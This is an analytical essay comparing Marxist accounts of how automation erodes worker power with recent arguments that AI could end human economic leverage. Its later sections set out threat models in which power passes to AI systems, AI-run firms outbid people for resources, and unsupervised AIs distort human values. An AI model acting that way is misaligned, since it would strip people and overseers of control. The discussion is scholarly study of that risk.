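# Worker power under automation: Marxist and labor-process accounts compared with AI disempowerment

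## What worker power is, and two claims about losing it

Worker power is the ability of workers to win concessions from employers or the state despite resistance, such as higher pay, shorter hours, a say over the pace of work or a pension law. Since the nineteenth century, Marxists and workplace researchers have argued that workers lose this power when machines take over their tasks. Since late 2024, writers on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) have argued more broadly that AI could end the economic leverage of nearly all people, perhaps including those who own the machines. Both groups start from the idea that people have influence partly because others need their work, but they disagree about what happens when that need shrinks or disappears.

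### Capital, wages and exploitation

*Power of Capital* (Reuss, 2020) defines capitalist economies by three features. Private owners hold, and can trade, the land, buildings and machines used in production. Some people agree to work for others for pay. Firms produce goods and services to sell at a profit. Capital here means those privately owned means of production, and wage labor means paid work under an employer's direction.

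Karl Marx distinguished labor, the work itself, from labor-power, the capacity to work, which workers sell for a wage. An employer who hires someone for a day has bought that capacity but still has to get a day's effort out of it. Marx assumed for the sake of argument that the wage covers the full value of labor-power, meaning what it costs to keep workers alive and fit for work. On that assumption, the conflict between worker and employer begins after hiring. *Forces of Labor* (Silver 2003), a study of labor unrest since 1870, summarizes Marx as saying that labor-power is inseparable from human beings, who complain and resist when employers work them too long, too hard or too fast.

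Suppose a worker adds $200 of value in a day, after subtracting the cost of materials and wear on the machines, and earns $120. The employer keeps the other $80, which Marx called surplus value. In the Marxist sense, exploitation is a relation in which one group gains from another's labor and therefore needs it. The need matters as much as the gain, because it gives workers leverage when they withhold their labor.

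The labor share is the part of national income that pays for work; the rest goes to owners of property as profit, interest and rent. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts the US labor share at around 60 percent for over a century. The share is only a rough guide to worker power, since it can fall either because unions weaken or because production shifts toward industries that use more machinery.

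Full automation is a state in which machines can do all economically useful work at least as cheaply as people. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. AGI could arrive without full automation. Software that matched every lawyer and engineer would still leave work on building sites until robots became good enough, and even capable robots would leave some work for people if they cost more to run than people's wages.

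### Where worker power comes from

The standard division of worker power into associational and structural power comes from the sociologist Erik Olin Wright's *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise* (2000). Wright counts as capitalists those who own and control the capital used in production, and as workers all employees without such ownership and control. (This leaves no middle class and no worker who owns stock, which Wright admits is unrealistic.) Workers get associational power from organizing collectively, through unions, parties, works councils, and seats on company boards. Structural power comes simply from workers' position in the economy, because they are scarce or because a stoppage would be costly. Silver splits structural power in two. Marketplace bargaining power rests on scarce skills, low unemployment, or the ability to leave the labor market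 and live on something other than a wage. Workplace bargaining power belongs to workers in tightly connected production, where a stoppage at one point halts much else.

After the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, low-paid workers in the United States had marketplace power because employers competed to hire them. Young workers without college degrees moved to better-paying firms. According to NBER's *Pandemic-Related Shifts in Low Wage Labor Markets*, real hourly wages rose 6.4 percent at the 10th percentile, near the bottom of the pay scale, between January 2020 and September 2022, but fell 0.7 percent at the median and 2.7 percent at the 90th percentile. *The Unexpected Compression* (Autor, Dube and McGrew, 2023) calculated that these changes reversed about a third of the growth over four decades in the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. The gains went mainly to people who changed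 employers.

It is open to dispute how much of this the tight labor market explains. *The recent compression of US wage inequality* (2025) credits government support and the savings people built up while services were closed, and adds that public praise for "hero workers" made raises seem fair. Under Silver's definition, savings are a source of marketplace power, as labor scarcity is, because they let people hold out for a better job. Dube's *The Wage Compression that Persisted*, which follows wages through November 2025, finds that most of the relative gains survived. But real pay at the bottom hardly grew that year, and Dube expects the gains to be vulnerable if unemployment rises.

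The classic case of workplace power is the sit-down strike in Flint, Michigan. On December 30, 1936, a militant minority of workers stopped the line and occupied two General Motors body plants. Unemployment was high and unions were weak, so the workers had little marketplace or associational power. Once the body plants and a plant that made most of Chevrolet's engines were shut, the company's output fell from 50,000 cars a month in December to 125 in the first week of February. By March 12 General Motors, until then fiercely anti-union, had signed a contract with the United Auto Workers.

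The cotton spinners of Lancashire, in northwest England, show that organization can win gains for workers with weak structural power. One spinner's machine could stop without halting the next, and according to Silver, the spinners' craft status owed more to their union than to any real monopoly of skill. Yet between 1869 and 1875 they won a series of strikes that secured agreed lists of piece rates, which lasted for decades. Their unions financed long regional strikes. They also paid for surplus workers to emigrate, which reduced what Marx called the reserve army, the unemployed and underemployed whose competition holds wages down. Spinners who emigrated to Fall River, Massachusetts, struck for Lancashire conditions and lost. Organization explains part of the difference, but British firms had also been first into the industry and could afford to pay more.

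A single invention can increase one kind of worker power and reduce another. The assembly line made craft skills less necessary, so employers could hire people with no industrial experience, whom the existing craft unions could not easily absorb. But it also let a few workers stop a whole plant. In economists' terms, the line was a substitute for craft skill because it replaced that skill, and a complement to the workers on the line because each made the other more valuable. Observers in the early twentieth century saw only the first effect and were sure the line would destroy labor movements. AI that could replace everyone on the line would leave no workers able to stop the plant.

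Later scholars have added to the scheme. In *Understanding Power Resources in Labour Relations*, Meardi lists institutional power, which lies in legal rights and bodies such as works councils, and societal power, which comes from allies and public legitimacy. Meardi also reports the criticism that the approach leaves out the power of capital.

### When worker power helps employers

Marxists and neoclassical economists usually agree that employers lose whenever workers gain power. Marxists reason that profit depends on exploitation. Neoclassical economists deny that competitive markets exploit anyone, and treat unions as monopolies that push wages too high. Wright proposed a different relationship, a curve with workers' associational power on the horizontal axis and capitalists' material interests on the vertical. The curve starts high, where workers are disorganized, falls as they organize,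 and rises again past a threshold, though not to its original height. It is called a "reverse-J" because it looks like a mirrored J.

Two effects combine to produce this shape. Organized workers limit employers' power to decide alone whom to fire, what to pay and how fast to run the machines. Most of this damage to employers comes early, because once a union can prevent arbitrary firing, extra strength does not prevent it any further. The benefits to employers come later, because only a well-organized movement can hold both its own members and employers to the bargains that produce them. Each firm would like to pay its own staff little while other firms pay theirs enough to buy its products, and strong unions can stop firms from undercutting one another in this way. In a boom, centralized unions can restrain inflation by holding back wage demands. German works councils give managers better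 information and make workers readier to accept new technology by giving them a part in deciding how it is introduced.

Wright also describes the curve as a series of games in which each class either cooperates with or opposes the other. When workers are very weak, employers lose little by fighting them, and workers do better to submit. When workers are moderately strong, resistance becomes worthwhile, and both sides fight. When workers are stronger still, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Each class would most like the other to cooperate while it does not, followed by mutual cooperation, then mutual struggle, and last, cooperating alone. Both would fight if they played only once, but over many rounds each can punish the other for breaking the bargain, so cooperation can last, though it still depends on the workers' ability to make trouble.

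Wright expects the curve to fall again if workers grow even stronger, because they would then threaten owners' control of investment. Swedish employers fought a 1970s plan for unions to buy controlling stakes in firms, even though the plan might have helped profits.

The evidence for the curve is suggestive. Wright cites economists Lars Calmfors and John Driffill's comparison of 18 rich countries from 1963 to 1985, which found that economies performed best where wage bargaining was either highly centralized or highly decentralized. This fits a dip in the middle of the curve. But the comparison measures economic performance rather than employers' interests, and it cannot show that employers do best when workers are disorganized. Wright concedes that direct evidence for that part is hard to find. The rising part of the curve also depends on workers being useful to employers, as producers or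 as customers.

### The two claims

The older claim belongs to Marxists and to labor-process writers, who study how managers organize and control work. Stripped of the disagreements among them, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Most people own no capital and must sell their labor-power to those who do.
2. Owners profit from workers' labor and so need it, which lets workers bargain by threatening to withhold it.
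3. Owners bring in machines that replace workers or simplify their tasks. Each worker becomes easier to replace, and the reserve army grows.
4. Workers therefore lose power to owners, at least until they find new ways to organize or new points at which to stop production.

The AI disempowerment claim has its fullest statement in Kulveit and colleagues, whose six steps reduce to four:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well. One reason is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy; another is that these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
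2. AI may become a better or cheaper substitute for people in almost all these roles, and competition will press firms and governments to use it.
3. As dependence on people falls, both reasons weaken. Losses in one area feed losses in another, for instance when companies use AI profits to influence policy.
4. People could end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, with no way back.

The second premise of the older claim is close to the economic part of the newer claim's first premise, and Kulveit and colleagues count unions' loss of leverage among the effects they expect. The two claims appear to differ, though, over who loses. In the Marxist claim, workers lose and owners win. Drago and Laine (2025) take a fairly similar view in *The Intelligence Curse*. They expect states and companies that live on AI revenue to stop investing in ordinary people, much as some oil-rich governments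 neglect their citizens, and they think humans will probably control these organizations "at least for a while". Kulveit and colleagues go further and consider that much power may pass to AI systems themselves, in which case owners would lose too. This loss of power need not involve any AI seizing it, or even poverty at first, since people could live well on redistributed wealth while losing their say over the economy.

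They also differ over whether the loss can be undone. Silver found that strong labor movements emerged almost everywhere mass production of cars expanded rapidly, so employers who moved away from one militant workforce ended up creating another. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a loss that is "effectively irreversible", and a summary of *The Intelligence Curse* warns of power structures that become "permanent and frozen".

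### AI in late 2026, and the evidence

The strongest AI models now work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision, alone or in large teams. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and have solved famous open problems in mathematics. They are weaker at open-ended research. Full automation, which would also need cheap and capable robots, is still hypothetical.

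Nobody can observe a fully automated economy, so the evidence on the AI claim is indirect. Marx's writings and the AI essays show what each side claims. Economic models show what would happen to wages and bargaining if machines could replace people, but the results depend on how fully the modeler assumes they can. Workplace studies and bargaining records cover real employers, but only under partial automation, and even there worker power is hard to measure. Meardi reports that since the 1980s union membership in rich countries has fallen from 30 to 15 percent of workers, and strike days from 400 to 20 per 1,000 workers, but cautions that membership is rarely an accurate indicator of union strength. Strike figures can mislead too, since textile workers in Silver's data had more waves of unrest than car workers but won less. Comparisons between countries show how governments behave when their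 revenue comes from oil, though oil states still need some people to run the wells and the army. Histories of technology and old forecasts of mass unemployment show how people have misjudged machines before, but in economies where displaced workers could still move into other work.

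## Marx's texts on machinery

In 1821 the English economist David Ricardo changed his position in a debate among economists over whether workers who lost their jobs to machines would find others, and Marx later took up parts of Ricardo's new position. Marx wrote about machinery in the *Grundrisse* ("outlines"), a set of private notebooks from 1857-58 first published in 1939, and in the first volume of *Capital* (1867). These two accounts conflict, and present-day writers on AI draw on both as well as on Ricardo's 1821 text. What these writers expect to happen to workers depends a good deal on which of the three texts they start from.

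### Ricardo changes his mind

In 1819 Ricardo told Parliament that workers had little to fear from machines. He reasoned that an employer who lays people off still has the capital that used to pay them, and will use it to hire people to make something else. Two years later he withdrew this claim in a new chapter of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, called "On Machinery". He had mistakenly assumed that a country's net income, meaning profits and rents, always rises together with its gross income, which also has to support the workers.

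Ricardo's example is a capitalist with £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 for wages. Each year the workers produce food and other necessaries worth £15,000, so the capitalist recovers the £13,000 and has £2,000 to live on. One year half the workers build a machine instead. By the end of the year the capitalist has a machine worth £7,500 and necessaries worth £7,500. The capitalist takes out the usual £2,000, which leaves only £5,500 for the next year's wages. The capitalist is as rich as before and still makes £2,000 a year, but more than half of the workers have lost their jobs.

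A second example uses horses instead of a machine. A farmer who employs a hundred men finds that the land would yield more if the food of fifty of them went to horses. The country's total output can then rise even though the farmer needs fewer people.

Ricardo did not expect machinery to do workers lasting harm as a rule. He argued that inventions come gradually and mostly affect how people invest new savings, rather than diverting money that already pays wages. Higher profits and cheaper goods also make saving easier, and the new savings should soon employ as many people as before. He opposed discouraging machinery because owners would then send their capital abroad, where it would employ nobody at home. Capital that stayed would always employ somebody, since people have to build and run the machines. Under the AI disempowerment claim, machines would no longer need people for this work.

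In *Capital*, Marx quoted one sentence from Ricardo's chapter on machinery, that machinery and labor are "in constant competition". Ricardo meant that employers often cannot use a machine profitably until wages rise. He also thought that demand for labor would grow more slowly than capital, because a growing part of each new investment would go into machines. Both ideas reappear in Marx's work.

Marx also continued Ricardo's attack on the view, still held by James Mill, John Stuart Mill and other economists, that machines automatically free enough capital to rehire the workers they replace. In *Capital Volume One*, he imagines a carpet maker who employs 100 workers at £30 a year each, then dismisses fifty of them and spends the £1,500 saved on a machine. This frees no capital, because the money that paid wages has been spent on machinery. If the machine cost only £1,000, the remaining £500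 could rehire about sixteen of the fifty at most, and in fact fewer, because part of it would have to buy materials for them to work on.

### Relative surplus value

Ricardo thought employers bring in machines not only because wages rise but also because whoever uses one first makes large profits until competition lowers the price. Marx accepted this reason and added a lasting gain for employers as a class, which depends on surplus value. Consider again the worker who adds $200 of value in a day and earns $120, and suppose the day lasts ten hours. The first six hours cover the wage and are what Marx calls necessary labor. The other four are surplus labor and bring the employer $80. An employer could get more by making the day longer, which produces what Marx calls absolute surplus value.

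Relative surplus value comes from dividing the same ten hours differently. Suppose better machines halve the labor it takes to produce the food, clothes and other things that workers buy. What used to cost $120 now costs $60, and if the wage falls to match, three hours cover it. Surplus labor rises from four hours to seven, and the employer keeps $140. The worker can buy as much as before and works as long as before. (In Marx's own figures the day is twelve hours, and necessary labor falls from ten hours to six.)

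The example assumes the wage falls as far as prices do. Workers with enough power could keep part of the gain, so relative surplus value can exist alongside rising living standards. Whether real wages actually fell is a separate question.

Marx explains how employers trying to undersell their rivals end up making goods such as bread cheaper for the whole working class, though none of them intends to. In his example, one worker makes twelve articles a day, which sell for a shilling (twelve pence) each, half for materials and half for the labor added. The worker's wage is five shillings a day and the employer's surplus value is one shilling. One employer then finds a way to make twenty-four articles a day with each worker. By Marx's count, each article now costs ninepence to make, while the market price is still a shilling. The employer charges tenpence, wins customers from the others, and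 makes three shillings a day from each worker instead of one. Competitors have to adopt the new method or lose their trade. When they have all adopted it, the price falls to ninepence and the extra profit disappears. The article stays cheaper, and if workers buy it, labor-power becomes cheaper for every employer.

All of this still requires workers. In notes made between the two main texts, *Marx's Economic Manuscripts of 1861-63*, Marx observed that machinery raises the rate of surplus value but reduces its amount, because a given capital employs fewer people. Ten workers who each do four hours of surplus labor provide forty hours in all. If machines let the employer manage with five workers, and each now does seven hours, the total is thirty-five. Three workers could provide at most thirty hours in a ten-hour day, even if their wages cost nothing. By this accounting, an economy without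 workers would have no surplus value, and Marx's disputed law of a falling rate of profit starts from the same idea. An individual employer can avoid the loss for a time by beating competitors, or can invest more and hire more people, but employers as a class cannot do without labor.

### Machines against strikes

Employers also bought machines to defeat strikes. Marx wrote in chapter 15 of *Capital* that one could compile a whole history of inventions made since 1830 for that purpose alone. His chief source is James Nasmyth, the inventor of the steam hammer, who told a government commission that he brought in machine tools a boy could supervise after the engineers' strikes of 1851. Nasmyth cut the number of grown men in the works from 1,500 to 750 and reported a considerable rise in profits. Marx's other main source is Andrew Ure, an enthusiast for the factory system who wrote in the 1830s.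 Ure praised the self-acting mule, a spinning machine, for restoring order among workers, and expected it to displace most male spinners.

The machines weakened the marketplace power that workers had from their skills. Once a machine can do a worker's specialized task, Marx writes, the worker becomes "unsaleable", like banknotes that a government has withdrawn.

The passage is vivid but weak evidence. Nasmyth and Ure both sided with employers and liked to present machines as a victory over labor. Ure also contradicted himself, as Marx noticed, claiming in one place that strikes sped up mechanization and in another that they had held back the factory system. Ure's forecast for the spinners was wrong, at least in Lancashire, where the strikes that Silver describes came decades after the self-acting mule.

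Marx blamed the way capitalists used machinery, not the machines themselves. He complained that economists of his day treated anyone who criticized this use as an enemy of progress. He compared them to Bill Sikes, the murderer in *Oliver Twist*, telling a jury that the knife was at fault and asking whether they meant to abolish knives. He thought a machine that lengthens the working day under a capitalist could shorten it under other owners, which complicates the common charge that he was a technological determinist.

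### The reserve army

Workers who lose their jobs to a machine look for others, and their competition holds down the pay of those who still have one. In chapter 25 of *Capital*, Marx based a theory of wages on this competition. When business is good, employers hire until few people are left looking for work. Wages rise, profits shrink and employers invest less. Higher wages also make it worth buying machines that were too expensive before, as Ricardo had argued. Layoffs follow, and wages fall until hiring is profitable again. In Marx's account, employers create the surplus of workers through their investment, whereas earlier economists had blamed low wages on workers having too many children.

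The reserve army thus weakens workers' marketplace power, and also their associational power, since an employer facing a strike can find replacements. It has these effects only while the unemployed could do the jobs of the employed. Marx's word "reserve" fits, because factory owners needed people they could hire at short notice when demand boomed. If machines did all the work for less than a person needs to live on, the unemployed would have nobody to compete with and employers would have no use for a reserve.

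Marx expected growing investment to keep drawing workers back. Suppose an employer spends £500 a week, £200 on materials and equipment and £300 on 300 workers at £1 each. After new machinery arrives, only £100 of the £500 goes on wages, and 200 workers lose their jobs. If weekly spending then grows to £1,500, the business employs 300 people again. At £2,000 it employs 400, a third more than before the machines, although its capital has quadrupled. Under the old methods, £2,000 would have employed 1,200.

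Marx wrote that workers were "continually both repelled and attracted", and employment in the cotton industry roughly followed this pattern. According to the factory returns he reprinted, the number of people working in United Kingdom mills rose from about 379,000 in 1857 to 453,000 in 1861, then fell to 401,000 in 1868, still above the 1857 level. The number of spindles rose throughout, from 28 million to 32 million. Marx attributed the fall in jobs to machines that owners had brought in during the American Civil War, but the war had also cut off much of the industry's cotton, and the figures alone don't show how much each cause contributed.

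Workers whom the factories did not rehire often became servants. By Marx's count from the 1861 census, England and Wales had 1,208,648 servants, a few hundred more than all their textile workers and miners combined. Ricardo had foreseen this, and had argued that workers should want the rich to spend their money on servants rather than fine furniture, because servants have to be fed. But this gave workers little security, since servants who went on strike could inconvenience a household but could not stop production as spinners could.

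### The Fragment on Machines

The notebooks of 1857-58, known as the *Grundrisse*, contain a very different argument. In a few pages written in early 1858, now called the "Fragment on Machines", Marx begins by contrasting tools with machinery. A craftsman's skill guides a hand tool, but in an automatic system with its own source of power, the skill is in the machines, and workers only watch over them and prevent interruptions. The knowledge built into the machines came from society as a whole, but it belongs to the owner, and workers encounter it as a power over them. Marx writes that direct labor has become "indispensable but subordinate" to science and to the organization of production.

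In the following pages, Marx describes a worker who has stepped aside from production and become its "watchman and regulator". He then uses the phrase "general intellect" once, in English, for the social knowledge that machines embody. He argues that the growth of machinery shows how far this knowledge has become a productive force and come to control social life.

Marx next argues in the *Grundrisse* that output has come to depend far more on science and machines than on hours of work, while capitalists still depend on hours of work because their profit comes from surplus labor. He therefore calls capital a "moving contradiction", since it reduces labor time to a minimum while keeping labor time as the only measure and source of wealth. He reasons that once direct labor is no longer the main source of wealth, labor time can no longer measure it, and production for exchange breaks down.

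Marx expects free time to follow the breakdown. By saving labor, capitalists unintentionally create spare hours, which they then try to turn into more surplus labor. If they save too much, they face a problem of realization: they have produced more than they can sell at a profit. As the problem grows, Marx writes, it becomes clear that workers must take possession of their own surplus labor. Necessary work would then shrink for everyone, and people would use the time to develop their abilities, which would make them still more productive. Wealth would be measured by disposable time.

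The Fragment predicts that workers will become marginal to production and that this will free them, because automation also weakens the owners' position. A capitalist who employs hardly any labor has hardly any surplus value, and the machines would be just as useful if everybody owned them. Kulveit and colleagues start from a similar loss of economic importance but conclude that it leads to permanent powerlessness. Unlike Marx, they do not assume that the owners' income depends on human labor.

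Marx's argument is weakest in explaining how workers would take over. In *Marx against Marx*, a close reading of the Fragment, Spence points out that the text contains no union, party or political movement, and that workers go from the margins to liberation by the logic of the system alone. People who have stepped aside from production have also lost much of their ability to stop it. The few who remain as overseers might have great workplace power, as the car workers at Flint did, but Marx does not say so, nor does he consider machines that need no overseers. In *Capital*, by contrast, Spence finds workers with a history, who build on the laws that limited factory hours and gain new capacities, for instance through education.

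### Prophecy or mistake

Marx left the notebooks unpublished, and a complete English translation appeared only in 1973. The Fragment got its name in 1964, when the journal *Quaderni Rossi* printed a translation by Renato Solmi. The journal belonged to Italian workerism, a current of Marxism that explained changes in capitalism as the result of workers' struggles. Antonio Negri, who came from workerism, gave a seminar on the notebooks in Paris in 1978. He ranked them above *Capital* as the high point of Marx's revolutionary thought.

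Negri, Paolo Virno and other later members of this tradition, often called autonomists, thought that Marx had foreseen in the Fragment an economy that runs on knowledge. They coined terms such as "immaterial labor" and "mass intellectuality" for work in which people mainly think, communicate and cooperate. If knowledge is the main productive force and much of it is in workers' heads, workers have less need of the capitalist. This attractive idea implies that workers gain a new kind of leverage just as the factory declines. Virno was more guarded than some of those who quoted him. In 1990 he compared citing the Fragment to the (western) film hero's habit of reciting the Old Testament in a tight spot, and he thought that capitalism had taken up the general intellect without the liberation that Marx expected to follow.

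*Radical Philosophy*'s essay *On the origins of Marx's general intellect* traces the phrase to William Thompson, a utopian socialist who warned in an 1824 book that knowledge could turn into a power against workers once it was separated from them in machines. The essay describes AI as a reminder that employers can measure and automate knowledge as successfully as manual labor. This counts heavily against the autonomists' hope, because engineers' knowledge gives them leverage only as long as their employer cannot get it elsewhere, for instance from an AI model.

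Michael Heinrich, a German scholar of Marx, thinks that the argument was wrong from the start and that Marx came to see this. Heinrich (2013), in *The ‘Fragment on Machines’*, breaks it into four steps and objects to each:

1. Direct labor disappears from production. Heinrich replies that employers do not mechanize without limit. A machine that makes 10,000 pieces before it wears out adds a ten-thousandth of its value to each, and an employer buys it only if it saves more than that in wages.
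2. Direct labor therefore stops being the great source of wealth. If wealth means useful things, Heinrich answers, labor was never their only great source, since soil and tools contribute as well. If it means value in Marx's sense, labor is still the source, including the labor that went into the machines.
3. Labor time stops being the measure of wealth. Heinrich denies this too, because the hours that a particular worker puts in were never the measure. Value depends on the labor that society needs on average to produce a thing.
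4. Production for exchange collapses. Heinrich finds this the weakest step, since it is unclear why a difficulty in measuring value should bring down an economy.

Heinrich attributes the weakness of this argument to the financial crisis of 1857. Marx had waited years for a crash, which he expected to bring revolution, and he wrote the notebooks in a hurry so as not to be too late. The crisis passed quickly and capitalism came out of it stronger. By 1867 Marx had worked out relative surplus value and could easily explain what had looked like a fatal contradiction. The French economist François Quesnay had asked why capitalists, who care only about exchange value, keep trying to lower the exchange value of what they sell. Marx replied that they care about the surplus value in the product, and that the same machines that make the product cheaper increase the surplus.

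Spence also rejects the Fragment but takes it less seriously as a forecast. In the months when Marx wrote it, he was also writing newspaper articles that explained the crisis by trade, debt and failing banks, without mentioning machinery. Spence concludes that the Fragment was a private thought experiment in which Marx pushed one concept as far as it would go, and which he then dropped.

Heinrich's account of what Marx finally believed is more convincing than the autonomists'. *Capital* covers the same developments as the Fragment in far more detail and never suggests that labor time will cease to measure value. Whether the Fragment's argument is sound is a separate question, on which Heinrich's case is strongest for partial automation. The objection to the argument's first step depends on wages being low enough to compete with machines. The reply to the second requires human labor somewhere,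 if only in the factories that build the machines. Under full automation there might be almost none. A defender of the Fragment could say that Marx's accounting breaks down at that point, but an economist who rejects the labor theory of value would see no reason for the economy to break down too.

### Which texts the AI arguments use

Mainstream economists who worry about AI tend to go back to Ricardo. Krugman (2026), in *Technology, Capital and Skills*, opens with Ricardo's 1821 change of mind about machinery and restates it as capital-biased technological change, which lowers the demand for labor and raises the demand for capital. Wages can then fall while the economy grows. The argument does not need Marx's theory of exploitation. Krugman is also less pessimistic about this effect of AI than he was a few months earlier, and more worried about what AI will do to the value of particular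 skills.

Marxists who expect AI to leave most people employed, but on worse terms, rely on *Capital*. Liu, in *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?*, argues that mass unemployment is unlikely to last under capitalism, because displaced workers become so cheap to hire that employers find uses for them and have less reason to buy robots. Liu's comparison casts Ricardo as the pessimist, which seems exaggerated, because Ricardo was confident that new savings would create new jobs. Liu's mechanism is plausible, but it fails once robots cost less than people need to live on.

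Post-work thought relies on the Fragment. Spence names Paul Mason's *PostCapitalism* and Aaron Bastani's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* among the books that build on it. Mason and Bastani both welcome automation as a way out of wage labor.

The AI disempowerment claim requires that owners be able to do without workers altogether, and none of the three texts describes such owners. Ricardo's example of fifty farmhands comes closest. Their employer feeds horses instead of them and gets a bigger harvest, and the only prospect Ricardo gives them is that someone else might employ them, in a factory or as servants.

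## The argument that AI ends human economic leverage

Long before 2024, writers on AI asked what would happen to people if nobody needed to hire them. Three texts from December 2024 and 2025 contain most of the argument that people would lose their leverage as well as their wages.

### Why powerful organizations look after people

In December 2024 Rudolf Laine, who blogs as L Rudolf L, published *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, a response to people who say money will stop mattering once AGI exists. Laine argues that today it is easy to buy machines with money but hard to buy talent. Investors often can't tell who is good, the best people are rare, and many of them care more about their work than about pay. For example, the Wright brothers, with the resources of a bicycle shop, beat Samuel Langley's well-funded attempt to build an airplane. With AGI, anyone with enough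 computers could copy an AI as good as the Wrights. Money would then buy results more reliably than ever, and people who start without money would lose their main way of gaining influence.

Laine applies similar reasoning to governments. Since the industrial revolution, states have grown stronger by educating their people and giving them some freedom, whereas feudal lords prospered by taking what they could from illiterate peasants. A government has to respond to a strike in an important industry because it depends on the strikers. People can also argue that money spent on them today will make the country stronger in ten years. Neither strikes nor this argument would put pressure on a government if AI ran the economy and the army.

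None of this implies poverty, since governments could pay everyone a basic income. Laine's best case is a richer and more unequal Norway where nobody can move up in society. In a worse case, the people who owned capital when AI replaced labor become a permanent aristocracy. Many readers took the essay to be about savings or the gap between rich and poor, so Laine added a note saying the main point was that society would have less reason to care about people at all.

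Laine reworked the essay for *The Intelligence Curse*, written with Luke Drago. Drago and Laine give two reasons why states and companies look after ordinary people: people bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten an organization's hold on power by voting or revolting. Silicon Valley firms gave programmers free meals and did their laundry because programmers were scarce and profitable. The programmers had what Silver calls marketplace power, and they didn't need a union to benefit from it. AI that replaced them would remove the first reason and, Drago and Laine think, weaken the second. They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average revenue of OECD countries, most of which are rich. If that share rose toward the share some resource-rich states get from oil, it would be a sign that governments were coming to depend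 on AI companies instead of workers.

### The six claims of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025. They presented a version at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, later that year as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They make six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees this.
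2. People control these systems explicitly, for instance by voting, and implicitly, because the systems need human work.
3. Both kinds of control weaken as that need shrinks.
4. The systems already reward some things that harm people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. A failure in one system can make failures in the others worse.
6. If the systems fail together, people could become powerless and eventually unable even to keep themselves alive.

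The distinction between explicit and implicit control matters most for worker power. People can exert implicit control without intending to. A government that let its farmers starve would soon run short of food, whether or not the farmers meant to punish it. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook this kind of control because every society has always had it.

A strike combines explicit and implicit control. Workers decide on it together, but it works only because the employer needs them. In Wright's terms, they use associational power to organize the strike and structural power to win it. AI that could do the strikers' jobs would leave their union intact but remove its main threat. Purchases also depend on implicit control, but less directly, through the wages most people use to buy things. Votes depend on it least, since a ballot counts the same whether or not the voter has a job.

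Kulveit and colleagues cite the 60 percent labor share and consumer spending, which is nearly 70 percent of gross domestic product, to show how much of the US economy currently consists of people's earnings and spending. Without wages, most households would need income from property or the government to keep directing production through what they buy. Both figures measure flows of money, though, and the labor share counts a chief executive's salary the same way as a cleaner's.

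### How the loss would begin and spread

*Gradual Disempowerment* gives four reasons why organizations would adopt AI quickly. Firms that hand over work and decisions to AI would outperform those that don't. Copying an AI requires only computing power, not the years it takes to train a person. Payroll taxes and employment law make human labor more expensive, and legislators may be slow to impose similar costs on AI. Once people expect AI to take over an occupation, students choose other subjects and employers cut training, so human workers become less competitive even before the AI is ready.

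At first, disempowerment might be only relative. People would control a shrinking share of a growing economy but could still live better than anyone does today. This would be hard to oppose politically, because many people would feel that life was improving. Kulveit and colleagues call disempowerment absolute when people can no longer secure what they need, which could happen if AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

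Losses of human influence in the economy, the state and culture would reinforce one another. If a government restricted AI to protect jobs, companies that profit from replacing people would spend some of those profits on lobbying and on winning over the public. A government that came to depend on taxes from these companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. It could also use AI to influence their beliefs, and they would find it harder to organize. People who had grown used to relying on AI would object less when companies handed more work over to it.

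Culture would also lose an old safeguard. In the past, groups whose beliefs made them unproductive or got them killed tended to lose out to others, but this would no longer hold if AI did the work. In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson rejects much of the paper but calls this a great point. He also asks why the economy, the state and culture would not keep one another healthy, given that they start out fairly healthy. Feedback loops alone don't explain why they would decline, because something has to push them in the wrong direction first. For Kulveit and colleagues, that is mainly competition.

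Two restatements of the argument give the process a different starting point. *Memetic Capture* (2026) starts with culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. Its evidence is the effect of recommendation algorithms on politics, which is more relevant to persuasion than to the loss of people's usefulness. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such teams outperform people without AI, but the AI distorts the values expressed in the teams' work, important work could drift away from human values while people still have jobs.

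The argument as a whole rests on four premises:

1. AI can replace nearly all human work.
2. Competition forces firms and governments to use it.
3. Institutions serve people because they need them.
4. People cannot undo the loss.

### Whether AI can replace nearly all work

The economics writer Noah Smith argues that most people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything. Because the supply of AI is limited, it would be profitable to use AI where it is most valuable and hire people for the rest. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, reports this argument and an exception Smith allows. If people can always turn more energy into more computing, using that energy to run AI might be more profitable than using it to keep humans fed.

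Another objection is that people will always want some services from other people. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects people's care for one another to give them a lasting advantage over AI. Drago and Laine answer with the example of teachers. Most parents would prefer a human teacher, but if they have no wages and the state gains nothing from educating children, the school may close for lack of money.

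This reply is convincing for public schools but less so for services to the rich. People who still had property income might pay well for human nurses or musicians. Those workers would have some marketplace power, but like the servants in Marx's census figures, they could not stop production.

### Whether competition forces people out

Davidson doubts that competition would be strong enough to make the people who run AI companies and countries give up control. A few countries and companies lead in AI, and the dozens of people who run them have selfish reasons not to compete so hard that they lose control. They also deal with each other repeatedly, so cooperation could last, as it can between employers and strong unions in Wright's model. Davidson adds that competition may push an owner to let AI run a business unsupervised, but gives the owner no reason to hand over the business or its profits.

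Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, expects ownership to mean less and less, because an owner who gives an AI a goal and lets it act freely will outcompete one who insists on approving each decision. Mowshowitz therefore thinks many AIs will act on their own, even if they never disobey or plot together. Governments could forbid this, but Mowshowitz points out that they have not managed to agree on slowing AI development, which involves far fewer organizations than using AI does.

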